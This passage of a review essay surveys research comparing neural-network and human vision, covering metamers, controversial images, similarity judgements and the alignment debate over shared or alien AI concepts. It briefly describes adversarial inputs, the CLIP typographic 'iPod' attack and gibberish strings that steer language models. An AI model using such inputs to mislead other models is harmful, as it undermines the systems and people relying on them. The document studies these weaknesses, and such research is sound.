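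People saw each image briefly and chose among 16 categories. They could recognise metamers made from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell for metamers made from later layers. For the last layers, many of the images looked like noise, and recognition was close to guessing for all ten ordinary networks tested. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on the stylised pictures that raise shape bias.

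Five of these ten networks ranked between first and 59th on a benchmark for predicting brain responses at the time, three of them in the top four. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant relationship between a network's Brain-Score results for any visual area and how well people recognised its metamers, even though the metamers came from the layer that best predicted that area. A network can therefore predict neural responses well from a layer that responds the same way to a bear and an image people can't recognise.

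Adversarial training made late-layer metamers much more recognisable, although less recognisable than photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so something about the training helps apart from the robustness it produces. Feather told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that "we don't really know why it has that effect".

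The metamers of an ordinary network were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. Across networks and layers, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has learned to ignore differences that neither people nor other networks ignore, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. People might have quirks too, just as they might have their own adversarial examples. The researchers reply that learning to recognise objects at least doesn't make quirks unavoidable, since changes to training and design reduced them.

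If the quirks belong to individual networks, an image optimised for several networks at once should contain fewer of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by adjusting each image for a few steps on one network, then on the next in turn. With four ordinary convolutional networks, the images stayed recognisable even when the researchers matched late layers. On average, networks correctly named about 42 per cent of the late-layer images, compared with under 20 per cent in most earlier experiments. Groups of transformers did worse. Robust transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise.

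This fits Chen and Bonner's finding that the brain is most likely to share the features that networks have in common. It is also mildly encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since one network's quirks tend not to recur in others. However, the scoring used other networks rather than people, and the result held mainly for convolutional networks, which have similar designs.

### Images that set two networks against each other

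A metamer test depends on a single network and a photograph. Golan and colleagues instead built controversial stimuli, images that two networks classify differently, and asked people to judge them. At least one of the networks must be wrong about each image, and the experimenters don't have to decide in advance what the image shows. For networks *A* and *B* and the digits 7 and 3, a simple measure of how controversial an image *x* is would be

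min{*p*_A(7 | *x*), *p*_B(3 | *x*)}

The score is high only if network *A* confidently classifies the image as a 7 and network *B* confidently classifies it as a 3. The researchers used a stricter version that also required each network to assign a low probability to the other's digit. They started from noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the score.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. In the second, 60 people did the same for CIFAR-10 categories. None of the 16 networks and simpler models predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. Images made to get two ordinary networks to disagree usually looked like nothing to people. One network still classified such images as digits, even though its training had included pictures without digits.

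When a robust network was paired with an ordinary one, people's judgements tended to match the robust network's. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the two robust networks ranked behind only a network trained partly to model the images themselves. But when both networks in a pair were robust, people often could not recognise the image.

An unrecognisable image shows that a network is confident when it shouldn't be, but we learn little from it about where the network places the boundary between dogs and lions. A better test of boundaries needs images that people can classify.

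### Four robust networks and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues made such images in 2026 with BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of numbers. They searched over those numbers instead of the pixels, so every result contained something like an object. They used two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all trained on ImageNet to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value.

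The images involved eight categories, including golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship. For each of the six pairs of networks and each of the 56 ways to assign the two networks different categories, the researchers kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 1,008. The planned eight searches per combination were enough to find all but 17 of them.

Sixty people each judged 168 images, and ten people saw each image. They had unlimited time to choose between the two categories the networks had picked and to say whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. As a benchmark, the researchers predicted each person's choice from the majority choice of the other nine.

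| What predicted a person's choice | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images made to target it | 48.6 to 51.3 |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the same images | 85.0 to 86.8 |
| Each of the four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| 17 further robust networks, on all the images | 60.7 to 73.2 |

Confusing images cannot explain the low scores in the first row. When people said they were certain, the four networks matched 48.0 to 52.6 per cent of their choices, while the majority choice among other people matched about 93 per cent. Even on images that all ten people classified alike, the networks did no better than chance.

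But the four networks' average in the first row has to be about 50 per cent whatever people choose, so it does not mean that robust networks guess. Each image has two possible answers and the two targeted networks give different ones, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. Two networks that each agreed with people on 95 per cent of all possible images would still average 50 per cent on the images where they disagreed with each other, because the researchers would have selected only images on which one of them was wrong.

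None of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated what would have happened if one of them had drawn its boundaries where people do. In the simulation, that network scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent and the other three averaged about 38 per cent. In the real data, people's choices split only 58 to 42 for the most lopsided pair, and even that was not a statistically significant difference. Each network was also often confidently wrong about images that people found easy.

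The researchers tested 17 networks that they had not used to make the images, chosen from the top of the RobustBench ranking, to measure how far robust networks in general differ from people. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. This gap of 14 percentage points is much smaller than the one in the table's first two rows, so much of that larger gap came from making images that targeted particular networks. The 14-point gap is still too large to fall within the range of variation among people.

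Some of the selection effect probably remains. The 17 networks learned from similar photographs with similar methods, so images that mislead the original four may mislead them too. Nobody searched for images on which people disagree, and doing so would lower the human figure. The 14 points therefore describe these images, not everyday pictures. The same caution applies to the 17 networks' agreement with one another, which was only 67.2 per cent, about the same as their agreement with people. Qian and colleagues found close agreement among robust networks, but they used pictures that weren't designed to make the networks disagree.

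The experiment also forced a choice between two labels, even for pairs like lion and container ship, which have no natural object halfway between them. People extended their categories to these odd images in much the same way as one another. Such agreement on new cases is part of having the same concept, so these boundaries are relevant to the concepts. The networks only partly matched people in how they handled these cases.

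### What robustness buys

Adversarial training shapes a category near each training image but does not directly teach the network where the boundary should lie further away, where the controversial images are. Even close to a training image, it can be wrong to keep the same label. Golan and colleagues cite experiments in which a person redrew an image, within the allowed amount of change, so that it showed something different, yet a perfectly robust network would keep the old label.

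Within these limits, adversarial training helps networks ignore more of what people ignore and makes their activity follow video more smoothly. *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) measured the angle between successive changes in a network's activity as a video plays. The angle is small when the activity moves in a nearly straight line. Human perception straightens natural video in this sense. Most adversarially trained image classifiers did too, whereas ordinary ones made the path more crooked than it was in the raw pixels. Networks built to withstand other kinds of disturbance, such as image corruption, did not show the same straightening.

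The benefits seem to be weaker for a network's more abstract features. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image at one stage of a network while the output unit for a category, such as "cup", stayed active. Maximizing the difference at the pixel stage mostly changed brightness and contrast, while doing so at a middle layer changed texture and at a late layer changed the object's pose. The study then tested whether 25 people and several other networks could identify the resulting images.

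For a robust ResNet-50, the images were easiest to recognise when the researchers had maximised the difference in pixels, and much harder when they had maximised it in a late layer. An ordinary ResNet-50 showed the opposite trend, so the robust network lost much of its advantage. The activity of the category units did not stay constant (in one test it fell by about a third), so these images are only roughly equivalent to the network. Still, the result suggests that adversarial training makes a network more human-like mainly in how it treats pixels, which are what the training manipulates.

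More training of the same kind may not close the gap between networks and people. Among the 17 networks that Reznik and colleagues added, neither the larger nor the more robust ones agreed better with people, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest trend. A different training goal may be more promising. In both experiments by Golan and colleagues, the model that best predicted human judgements had learned what the pictures in each category look like, as well as or instead of how to tell the categories apart. Kriegeskorte, in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, takes this as evidence that human vision combines both kinds of computation. A network that models pictures learns something about images far from any boundary, where a classifier's training does not ensure that it is right. But Golan and colleagues used handwritten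 digits and tiny photographs, and nobody has yet shown that the advantage holds for boundaries between ImageNet categories.

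## Do networks group objects as people do, and can they be taught to?

Human categories come in levels. A spaniel is a dog, a dog is an animal, and an animal is a living thing. Controversial images test the boundaries between categories but not how the categories are related. A network could draw the boundary between dogs and lions exactly where people do and still treat both as more similar to a brown rug than to a goldfish. Researchers therefore use similarity judgements to study the relations between categories.

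### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Whether two objects seem alike can depend on the third. A person may pair a lemon with a banana when the third object is a tennis ball, but with the tennis ball when the other object is a hammer. Psychologists have collected 4.7 million of these choices for the 1,854 objects in THINGS, a public database of photographs.

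Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used these choices to work out which properties people go by. They gave each object *i* a value *w*ᵢₘ, zero or higher, on each dimension *m*. The similarity of two objects is then

*S*ᵢⱼ = Σ *w*ᵢₘ*w*ⱼₘ

The object outside the most similar pair is the most likely to be chosen as the odd one out, with probabilities given by the same kind of formula that Avitan and Golan used. A program adjusts the objects' values on each dimension to make people's choices as probable as possible, while a penalty pushes most values to zero. It starts with 150 dimensions and discards those on which almost all objects have values near zero.

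Suppose the values for food and roundness are 2 and 1 for a lemon, 2 and 0 for a banana, and 0 and 2 for a tennis ball. The similarity is 4 for lemon and banana, 2 for lemon and ball, and 0 for banana and ball. The ball is then the odd one out with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e² + e⁰), or 87 per cent. An observer with the same dimensions but half the values for food would instead pick the banana 67 per cent of the time. Two systems with the same dimensions can therefore group objects differently.

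To compare a network with people, Mahner and colleagues treated VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, as another participant. For 20 million sets of three pictures, they found the pair with the most similar activity in the layer before the output and counted the remaining picture as the network's choice. The same program produced 68 dimensions from people's choices and 70 from the network's.

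Two experts labelled each dimension as semantic (such as "food-related"), visual (such as "round" or "green") or a mixture, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while VGG-16 had a larger share of visual and mixed ones. Four other networks also leaned towards visual dimensions, though CLIP, which learned from captions, did so less.

Across all pairs of objects, the human and network similarities correlated at 0.55. Individual human and network dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even those that seemed to match differed in content. The network's animal dimension was low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and mesh. The researchers removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones decided each choice, and found that people and the network often picked the same object because of different dimensions.

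The difference partly reflects the task. A person who sees a banana can use the knowledge that it is food, whereas VGG-16 learned only to name pictures. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether the human visual system has a similar visual bias when it first recognises an object.

### Fine and coarse categories

Larger networks do not necessarily group objects more like people do. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements, while its training data and training objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not objects related to royalty or sport.

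Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) later traced much of the mismatch to the broadest categories. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in *Nature* in 2025, they argue that networks capture which breeds of dog are alike but not that dogs and fish belong together as animals. One vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

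To measure this, they asked 473 people to pick the odd one out at three levels. They compared each network's choices with the majority's, and each person's choices with the majority of the other people's:

| Type of choice | Ordinary networks (% agreement) | People (% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse, among broadly different categories | 36–57 | 62 |
| Fine, within one category | 46–63 | 66 |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94 | 89 |

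Guessing would give 33 per cent, so the worst networks had almost no human-like organisation at the coarse level. They did best at category boundaries, which is unsurprising because image classifiers learn to separate categories. Training penalises a classifier for confusing a lizard with a fern, but does not reward it for placing the lizard nearer to a horse than to the fern.

Neither richer training nor more natural pictures solved the problem. Google's multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only as well as the better image networks or slightly better. Networks trained on the more natural pictures in EcoSet did badly. Both Gemini models are well over a year old, so newer ones may do better.

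### Monkeys, children and adults

If networks differ from human adults mainly in abstract groupings, they might resemble monkeys or children more closely. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Wenjie, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 networks with macaques, US adults and children, and adults from the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. In each of three tasks, the participant chose the picture that best matched a sample. The first task depended on what objects look like and mean, the second on how regular a shape is, and the third on relations between things.

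As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices moved further from those of human adults. Yet RSA showed that the networks' internal geometry shared structure with that of every human group. Another abstract of the study, *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), reports that larger networks sometimes did better with shapes and relations but could be worse at matching human semantic groupings.

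Wenjie and colleagues suggest that such networks may reflect an earlier stage of development or evolution rather than a fundamentally different kind of mind. This is possible, but networks and monkeys could differ from human adults on the same tasks for different reasons.

Research on monkeys also shows that different choices need not reflect different kinds of representation. In *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*, Li, Boni and colleagues (2026) gave monkeys, preschoolers and Tsimane' adults a matching task with geometric shapes and modelled their choices as a weighted mixture of three similarity measures. Two came from CORnet, a network modelled on the ventral stream, one from the layer representing V1 and one from the layer representing IT. The third counted symbolic properties, such as right angles and parallel sides.

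Monkeys, preschoolers and adults all relied on both the IT-like and symbolic measures. The weight on the IT-like measure was 0.76 for monkeys, 2.95 for preschoolers and 3.77 for adults, while the weights on the symbolic measure were much closer, at 0.50, 0.89 and 0.51. Li and colleagues conclude that the species differ in degree rather than in kind. Networks and human adults could also differ in degree, though this experiment did not test that.

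### What language adds

Words group objects by what they are as well as how they look, so learning from text might provide the semantic structure that image networks lack. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among the 1,854 THINGS objects from a language model and a multimodal model. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now several generations old.

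The models' choices yielded 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret. Some were semantic, such as "animal-related", and others perceptual, such as "fine-grained pattern". Objects clustered by meaning much as they do in human judgements, and the dimensions matched activity in brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places. The multimodal model's choices were closer to people's than the language model's, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025). Du and colleagues describe the representations as fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical.

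Training on text alone can produce part of this structure. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text develop representations that predict human judgements and match brain activity. But *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that the models did not recover features tied to the senses and movement.

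Good agreement on the odd-one-out task also doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. In *Aligned Machine*, a benchmark from November 2026, multimodal models agreed with human judgements in 59 to 64 per cent of picture comparisons and in a smaller share of text comparisons. Each figure rests on only 100 comparisons, so small differences between models mean little.

Human-like groupings in a language model are weaker evidence for natural abstractions than the same groupings would be in a network trained only on pictures. The people who wrote the model's training text had already sorted the world into categories such as animals, tools and food. The model may have learned those categories from their words, even if nothing in the world would lead other learners to them.

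### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

Some units in CLIP look even more like concepts. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that responded to a particular person in any form. One fired for photographs of the actor Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. OpenAI, which built CLIP, notes that researchers recorded such cells in the medial temporal lobe, using electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy. This region lies beyond the ventral stream and is important for memory.

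Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe similar units in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him and to the written word "spider". Others respond to an emotion, a season or a region of the world. An older image network had a unit that responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

Like the human neurons, these units respond to the same subject across very different images, which texture cannot explain. But CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, and this training strongly favoured connecting a subject's appearance with its name. Most of the people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own, and a unit for one person also responds weakly to people associated with them, as a Barack Obama unit does to Michelle Obama. Goh and colleagues therefore compare the units to topics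 and warn that calling them "concept neurons" could lead people to overinterpret them.

CLIP's mistakes support that warning. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. A person who can read the word still sees a meerkat. CLIP had connected the word with the object but did not reliably distinguish a picture of something from a picture of its name, a distinction people make whenever they read a label.

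### Language models and the monkey's brain

Language models can also predict activity in the human visual cortex, even though they have never seen a picture. Some researchers took this as a sign that language shapes how people see. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, tested the idea on animals that have no language. They used recordings from four people and six macaques who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Vision networks received the photographs, while language models received only captions that people had written for them. The researchers then fitted linear mappings to the brain responses and obtained these average scores:

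| Brain area | Vision networks | Language models | Networks trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

Language models predicted activity in the monkeys' IT about as well as in the human areas, so the models' success in people is not evidence that learning language has reshaped human vision. Conwell and colleagues attribute that success to structure in the visual world that captions also reflect, such as which objects tend to appear together.

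They also predicted activity in human visual cortex from macaque IT, the best vision network and the best language model. Of the variance these three predictors together explained, 67 per cent was shared between macaque IT and at least one of the models. The vision network alone explained another 18 per cent, and the language model alone explained 15 per cent. If language were the main difference between the species, the language model should have had the larger unique share.

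The control does not rule out every effect of language on the human brain. The captions described visible scenes, and Conwell and colleagues cite other studies in which language models failed to predict visual responses to events in motion or to more abstract features of a picture. They also compared blood flow in people with electrical activity in monkeys, which could hide or create small differences between the species.

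A model that receives only a few sentences about each photograph reaches about 77 per cent of the average vision network's brain score in macaque IT and 91 per cent in the human areas. Knowing what a picture contains is enough to earn much of the score, so a high score is weak evidence that a network extracts that content from the image as the brain does. Macaque IT and human captions evidently reflect some of the same structure, which the monkey cannot have learned from words. This gives modest support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for visible objects and scenes.

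Human judgements show a similar overlap. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), people judged how similar 100 scenes were to one another, using either photographs or captions. Both sets of judgements matched brain responses to the photographs in similar visual areas.

### Training networks on human judgements

Collecting enough human judgements to train a large network would be expensive, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first trained a teacher to imitate them. They took SigLIP, a network that had learned to match pictures with text, and applied a linear transformation to its activity *x*:

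*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*

They chose *W* and *b* so that similarities between the transformed activities predicted both people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS and how uncertain people were. The teacher matched 61.7 per cent of choices on new triplets. Because people disagree with each other, no model could match more than about 66.7 per cent.

They then ran ImageNet photographs through the teacher and grouped them into broad clusters. From these they assembled any number of new triplets, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher supplied a probability *p* for each of the three possible choices. The researchers trained other networks to produce similar probabilities *q* by minimising

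Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A penalty kept the networks' weights close to their original values to preserve what they had already learned.

The networks' agreement with people rose to 66–69 per cent on coarse choices and 59–63 per cent on fine ones. The coarse scores exceed the human figure of 62 per cent, but this does not mean the networks judge more like humans than people do, because the measure compares each observer with the majority. A network trained to give typical answers avoids the individual quirks that lower a person's score.

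Training also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. On coarse choices, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. In the networks' representations, lizards moved closer to other animals and further from plants. In a follow-up study, every participant agreed more often with the trained network than with a comparison network when the two disagreed.

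The training helped with tasks that did not involve similarity judgements. The researchers gave four networks one labelled example of each category in ten sets of pictures, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. Accuracy also rose when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

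### Training networks to look where people look

A network can also learn which parts of a picture to use. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, introduced a method called Harmonization, which uses the human importance maps from the ClickMe game. During ordinary training on ImageNet, it adds a second term to the error:

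total error = labelling error + *λ* × mismatch between the maps

The method compares the network's map with the human map at several resolutions, so the network must match both the general region and the finer detail. The number *λ* sets how much the match counts.

Before harmonization, the best of 84 networks agreed with people's maps 38 per cent as well as those maps agreed with one another. Harmonization raised a vision transformer's agreement on this measure from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent and improved its accuracy on ImageNet by 4 per cent. The method directly rewards agreement, so some increase was to be expected.

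A separate experiment by Fel and colleagues is more informative. They showed 199 people pictures with only some of the important pixels visible and asked whether each contained an animal. The harmonised transformer's accuracy grew with the number of visible pixels in a more human-like way than the ordinary transformer's did, although nothing in its training required this. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonised networks also respond to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way. But the original study harmonised only four networks, none as large as CLIP.

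### Does teaching count for or against natural convergence?

The need for human judgements and importance maps counts against a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that networks will learn human groupings without being taught them. Ordinary training left coarse categories poorly organised, and using a larger network did not fix this. Linsley and colleagues conclude that further gains in human-likeness "will not come for free from internet data".

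The researchers had to change little, which is evidence for the opposite view. A linear transformation can reweight and combine a network's features, but it can't recover a distinction missing from the network's activity. SigLIP must therefore already have encoded much of the information needed to group lizards with horses but given it too little weight, like the observer who undervalues food and picks the banana. However, SigLIP had learned from human-written text, so its features were not independent of human concepts. The other networks became more like one another after training, but they had all been trained to imitate the same teacher.

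This fits Maxwell's weaker hypothesis, since the human groupings are among those a network can learn. A defender of the stronger version could point to the gains in accuracy. If the groupings were just a human habit, teaching them to a network should not make it better at other tasks.

But people also chose the categories in those tasks. A network that groups objects as people do should learn a new human category from one example more easily, whether or not the category is natural in Wentworth's sense. A fairer test would be to train one network on human groupings and another on equally orderly groupings that are not human, then compare them on a task that human labels do not define, such as predicting how objects will move when they collide.

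## Does the evidence favour shared or alien concepts in advanced AI?

Writers on AI alignment have used the same experiments to support opposite forecasts. Some expect capable AI systems to think in roughly human concepts, citing the match between networks and visual cortex, while others cite adversarial examples and expect the opposite. Both groups generalise from image networks, most of which only name objects, to systems with far broader abilities. Both could also be wrong about the image networks themselves, because the match with visual cortex and the adversarial examples may have causes unrelated to concepts.

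### The case for convergence

Jacob Cannell, who has written about neuroscience and AI since 2010, expects AI systems to represent the world much as people do, partly because physics allows only a narrow range of efficient ways to compute. He argues that evolution and engineers should therefore arrive at similar ones.

The other reason comes from *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, where Cannell argues that a language model trained on internet text becomes a partial copy of the minds that wrote it. Engineers can copy a network whose weights they cannot see by training a second network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, a technique called distillation. Cannell sees learning to continue internet text as a similar process, because the text is an enormous collection of outputs from human brains. This argument does not require brains and networks to find the same solution independently.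 Yudkowsky had argued that human minds occupy a tiny corner of a vast space of possible minds. Cannell replies that the size of the space doesn't matter if all the training data come from that corner.

As evidence, Cannell lists human-like weaknesses in the language models of 2023, which were bad at multiplying numbers and susceptible to flattery. The conclusion is only about how such systems think, and Cannell does not claim that they will be safe.

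In an online discussion of this view, a critic offered the counterexample of an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, which could learn from the same text by considering every program that might have produced it. The critic argued that it would predict people's words extremely well without representing anything the way people do. Cannell answered that such a predictor would end up simulating the people who wrote the text. The critic replied that having human minds inside its model would not mean the system used them to make its own plans, and that only examining its internal representations could settle the matter.

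Comparisons with visual cortex are one attempt at such an examination, but most cannot answer the critic's question. *Representation with a capital 'R'* distinguishes information a system merely encodes from information it uses, and argues that RSA and fitted mappings are poor at detecting use.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts part of Cannell's view in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. Byrnes distinguishes the learning algorithm, which determines how a system changes with experience, from the resulting trained model. He leans towards thinking that there is one natural, practical learning algorithm. AI researchers have arguably reinvented some of the brain's methods, such as learning from errors in predicting sensory input. But Byrnes expects trained models to vary greatly, because the same brain-like algorithm, given a thousand different reward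 functions, could produce a thousand different sets of desires and moral intuitions.

The comparisons with visual cortex measure what networks have learned, so Byrnes's agreement about algorithms does not directly support them. However, Byrnes's example concerns goals, which depend on rewards far more directly than the ability to recognise a dog does. An AI could therefore still learn visual features similar to those in humans even if its goals were different.

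Byrnes also doubts some of the evidence for a single solution. Distributed representations and adjustable weights came into AI from neuroscience, so AI researchers did not rediscover them independently. Their success is still some evidence, because less brain-like approaches to AI have done worse. Byrnes also sees no reason why a completely different algorithm couldn't get equally close to the physical limits on efficiency.

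### The valley of confused abstractions

If networks are converging on human representations, their inhuman errors need an explanation. Callum McDougall offered one in a 2021 review of the evidence on natural abstractions. He used a curve sketched by Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the inner workings of networks. Evan Hubinger had described the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

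The curve shows how easily people can interpret models as they become more capable. Very simple models are easy to interpret. For example, a linear regression that predicts house prices has one weight for each input, and anyone can read the weights. More capable models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. With more capacity, their concepts become crisper and interpretability rises again until the models reach about human level. Beyond that, Olah expected interpretability to fall as models moved to concepts that were still crisp but "now quite alien".

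Olah's example of rising interpretability was that InceptionV1, an image network, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. The later fall in interpretability, in still stronger networks, was a hypothesis. Hubinger suspected that it would only reflect the limits of a human interpreter, and that with help from AI, interpretability might keep rising or level off. Such help could let people understand a network's concepts even if those concepts were alien.

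McDougall placed the image networks of 2021 in the "valley of confused abstractions", the dip before human level. On this reading, their texture bias comes from learning from still photographs. Our ancestors saw a moving world, and a hunter who studied the pattern of a tiger's fur instead of reacting to the large orange shape would not have survived long. McDougall therefore expected networks trained on video to rely more on shape.

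According to McDougall, adversarial examples arise because the training pictures do not show a network which differences matter to people, so it draws its boundaries too close to ordinary images. More pictures of the same kind would not fix this. A third oddity was a unit that responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs. McDougall suggested that the network had more features to represent than units, and that a larger network might separate the features. CLIP's Spider-Man unit seemed to show that this separation had begun.

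The shape of the curve indicates how much of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Any rise after the valley supports the hypothesis, because models' concepts are becoming more human as the models gain ability. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, the curve would not fall again after this rise. McDougall thought this unlikely, especially for tasks where people have little relevant knowledge.

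Later results only partly support the rise. Larger networks tend to rely more on shape and make more human-like mistakes, and CLIP kept about as much of its accuracy as people did when researchers weakened shape or texture. But larger networks are hardly better at predicting activity in IT, and CLIP still gives images of noise very high scores for "bedroom". The prediction about video remains largely untested. Networks trained on video still used changes in appearance to track motion, which suggests that training on video alone does not make a network see as primates do.

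A network can also be easier to interpret without being more human-like. In Olah's example, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) was easier to interpret than AlexNet, but it chose shape less often in the original cue-conflict test, so it was less human-like in this respect. A unit that cleanly detects fur is easy to interpret, even if people would not use fur to identify the animal.

Another weakness is that the curve can fit almost any result. A weak network that makes inhuman errors can be placed in the valley and a strong one past the peak, because nobody has established where either point lies. Comparisons with children could help. If a network's concepts are merely confused, they should resemble the immature concepts of children, who also have limited experience. If they are different but equally useful, that would suggest that several sets of abstractions are possible at the same level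 of ability. Wenjie and colleagues compared networks with children and monkeys, but networks and children could both differ from adults without resembling each other.

### Adversarial inputs as evidence for alien concepts

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that AI systems seem to have alien concepts, and cited their vulnerability to adversarial inputs as the main evidence. A system can be vulnerable even when it otherwise seems to understand a concept well, and people generally can't predict how it will go wrong.

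Krueger's main concern is trust. When a person passes the bar exam, we can infer a good deal about what else that person knows, because we know how human abilities go together. We can infer less when an AI system passes, because it may reach its answers in a way that fails on cases the exam did not cover.

One reader suggested that such failures might come from differences in how systems process sensory input rather than differences in concepts. Someone who mistakes a coat for an intruder in the dark still has the ordinary concept of an intruder. If AI systems make this kind of mistake, better vision might fix it, but a mismatch in concepts could be much harder to fix. The reader also asked whether anyone had tested leading multimodal models with images altered in this way. Krueger called the distinction a good point and knew of no research framed in those terms.

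Two existing findings favour the sensory explanation. Blurring pictures to imitate what people take in at a glance made CLIP's mistakes more like people's without retraining it. Sites in monkey inferior temporal cortex are also at least as easy to disturb as units in robust networks. If monkeys recognise objects reliably despite this sensitivity, fragile signals in a network don't necessarily mean that its concepts are alien.

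Other results fit the sensory explanation less well. Attacks transferred between networks with different architectures if the training method was the same, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. What a network learned to do therefore seems to matter more than its architecture. All ten viewers classified many of Reznik and colleagues' controversial images alike, yet robust networks often disagreed with those viewers. CLIP labelled a picture of something else "iPod" because that word was written on it, so it had recognised the word correctly but treated it as the object.

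In an image classifier, the two explanations are hard to separate because a single chain of layers turns pixels into a label, with no clear point where vision ends and concepts begin. With a multimodal model, researchers could also describe the same case in words. If the model classifies a cat in elephant skin as a cat from the description but as an elephant from the picture, the fault is probably in its vision. If it gets both wrong, the fault is more likely to be in its concept.

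Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to make networks classify altered pictures as people do, and have not succeeded. Making an AI system follow human values across every possible combination of pictures and text may be harder still. Salvatore and colleagues expect language models to have a similar weakness, in which exponentially many strings of gibberish lead a model to predict the same next word with high probability. They add that attackers can already exploit such strings.

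Part of this follows from counting. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. There are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. The model must rank some token first after each string, so the average token comes first after about 10⁸⁹ of them. The same would hold for any predictor forced to answer, whatever its concepts. High confidence in those answers still needs explaining, as it did for images of noise. The warning is therefore better supported as a claim about reliability than about alien concepts.

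### Agreement without natural abstractions

A review of the neuroscience, written for alignment researchers after a 2024 project, found only weak evidence that brains and current AI systems naturally converge on the same representations. It gave the most weight to experiments that use a network to design inputs and test their effect on the brain. Its author would hesitate to base any major decision on the evidence, partly because the results vary so much with the measure of similarity.

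The review also points out that the natural abstraction hypothesis requires the agreement to come from the structure of the world, but it could have several other sources.

The measure itself can make two systems look more alike than they are. *Dogs aren't Cars* examines centred kernel alignment, a common way to compare the representations of two networks. When the pictures cover many categories, two networks can score well because both separate dogs from cars, even if they differ in which dogs they represent as similar. In that study, the lowest-capacity networks matched each other most closely. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* similarly shows that any two systems that classify objects can easily get a high RSA score. Avitan and Golan consider a high score unlikely to arise by chance when researchers have not fitted the model to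 the data, but much harder to interpret when they have.

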